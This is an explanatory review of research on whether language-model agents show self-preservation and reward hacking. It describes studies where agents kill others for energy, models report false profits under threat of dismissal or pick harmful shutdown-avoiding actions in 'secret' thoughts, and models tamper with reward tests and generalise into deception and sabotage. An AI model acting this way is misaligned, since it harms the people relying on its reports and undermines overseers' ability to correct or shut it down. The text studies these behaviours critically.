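Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave their agents no goal. Their simulation was based on Sugarscape, a well-known model from the 1990s in which simple agents compete for food on a grid, but language models controlled the agents. Moving used two units of energy, staying put used one, and finding food gave 50. The researchers told the agents in the prompt that they would die if they ran out of energy, and that they could share energy or kill one another to take it.

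In the most extreme test, two agents stand side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. An agent can roughly double its remaining time by killing the other, but it will still die. In a second version, the researchers added one sentence to the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game."

| Model | Attacked, normal prompt | Attacked, game prompt | Shared, normal prompt | Shared, game prompt |
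| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Two smaller GPT models never attacked either. The percentages are all multiples of a sixth, which suggests that each comes from about six trials. If so, GPT-4o attacked five times with the normal prompt and once with the game prompt, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. According to the paper's text, Gemini-2.5-Flash's aggression disappeared under the normal prompt, but this contradicts the paper's table.

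Masumori and Ikegami think GPT-4o's attacks may reflect a real survival instinct, because it mostly stopped attacking when told the situation was a game. But the result also fits the view that GPT-4o has no such instinct and was following the story in its prompt. A deep-seated drive would presumably be harder to switch off, and the normal prompt reads like the opening of a survival story. Telling the model it is a game turns the prompt into a different kind of story.

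Telling a model that it is only playing a game could also be dangerous. If that is false, the model may treat real systems as carelessly as it would a simulation.

In another of Masumori and Ikegami's experiments, the prompt told an agent to fetch treasure within 20 steps. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When the route crossed poison that the prompt said would soon kill the agent, four models complied in only a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude-Sonnet-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro always did. It's hard to see a general survival instinct in these results, since Gemini-2.5-Pro killed for energy in half its trials but walked into the poison every time.

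### Threats of dismissal

Other studies replace the game with a job. *Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model prepares a company's annual reports under threat of dismissal if the company keeps losing money. Four models reported the two profitable years correctly every time. By the third loss-making year, three of them reported a false profit in four out of five runs, and the fourth in two out of five.

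The threat of dismissal was also present in the profitable years, when there were no losses to hide. The comparison therefore can't separate a wish to avoid dismissal from a tendency to give the board good news. Testing the same losses without the threat would help distinguish the two.

Lu and colleagues also wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a model must choose between an ethical action that may lead to its shutdown and a harmful one that preserves it. They asked each model for a public thought and a secret inner thought, with a choice in each. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful action in 0.9% of its public thoughts and 92.7% of its inner ones. For Claude Opus 4.1, the figures were 1.5% and 2.9%.

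Asking a model for a secret thought alongside a public one strongly suggests a story about a deceitful machine, so the inner choices may show what the model thinks such a character would do. Lu and colleagues instead treat them as a sign of what guides the model's actions. Their results look very different from those of Roth and colleagues, who found that threatening to replace a model barely affected how often it cheated. One reason may be that Lu and colleagues offered self-preservation as one of two explicit options, while Roth and colleagues counted what models did when they could also just keep playing.

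### A drive, a role or a means to an end

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that models absorb survival habits from human writing. A more cautious review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), finds weak evidence of self-preservation in two other prominent studies, but says the models might also have been playing a role or following what they took to be instructions. Both studies used dramatic situations that made the threat very obvious, so their results could reflect either a lasting tendency or a reaction to the script.

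A model may also protect itself because it can't finish its task otherwise. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues that behaviour resembling self-preservation can be a side effect of pursuing any goal competently. The simpler game agents in earlier sections behaved this way because an agent that expects more points later has a reason to stay alive, even if survival itself isn't rewarded. If this explanation is right, a model will sacrifice itself when the task calls for it, as three models did in the poison experiment.

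Better experiments could tell these explanations apart. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes giving a model the performance figures of two AI systems, one in use and one that might replace it. The model considers the same figures once as the system in use and once as the possible replacement. In a neutral version, it judges them as an outsider. If its judgement changes with the role, the figures can't explain the change. However, this wouldn't rule out role-play, since the prompt still assigns the model a part.

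A model can also appear safe because it has misunderstood its environment. One of Çağatan and Zhao's worlds contains a tile, marked I, that may shut the agent down, and a safe agent should not try to get around it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well because it walked straight onto the tile, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the I for an object to collect.

### When honest play stops paying

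Roth and colleagues found more cheating in harder games, but didn't train the models. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found a similar pattern when they trained two small language models to solve programming problems. They left a loophole that let the models tamper with the tests that determined their reward.

Both models tried to cheat from the start, but did it badly and earned little reward. After about ten training steps, they began solving the problems honestly. Many problems were too hard for them, and after about 25 steps they went back to cheating, this time successfully. This pattern appeared in all five repetitions with each model.

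With easier problems, one of the models never went back to exploiting the loophole. The other, which solved fewer of them, did. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models went back to the loophole. So a level that is far too hard can waste training time, and if it also has a loophole, exploiting it may be the only thing the model learns. This is another reason to start with easy levels.

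The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* also links hacking to reinforcement learning. It compares two closely related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on the same tasks. R1-Zero, which was trained with much more reinforcement learning, exploited loopholes substantially more often.

### Whether cheating spreads

An Atari agent that learns to exploit a bug in Q*bert can't use that skill for much else. But a language model uses the same network to play games, write code and answer questions, so a habit it learns in one task might show up in another.

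Two experiments from 2025 give evidence that this can happen. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* cites one by Taylor and colleagues, in which models trained on harmless examples of reward hacking later hacked in new ways and sometimes behaved harmfully in unrelated situations. In the other, MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a model about possible hacks, then trained it on programming tasks that Anthropic used in its own training. The model learned to cheat on the tasks, then began to deceive and attempt sabotage in other settings, which nobody had trained it to do.

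When the researchers told the model in its training prompts that hacking was acceptable, it still learned to hack, but this no longer led to other kinds of misconduct. One interpretation is that, without such prompts, being rewarded for breaking the rules taught the model that it was the sort of system that breaks them.

These experiments used written examples and programming tasks, so they don't show whether a model that learns to exploit a game for points would become less honest elsewhere. Games might carry less of this risk, because exploiting the rules is often an accepted part of play. A builder could test this by training two copies of a model on the same flawed game, telling only one that exploits are allowed, and comparing how they behave on tasks outside the game.
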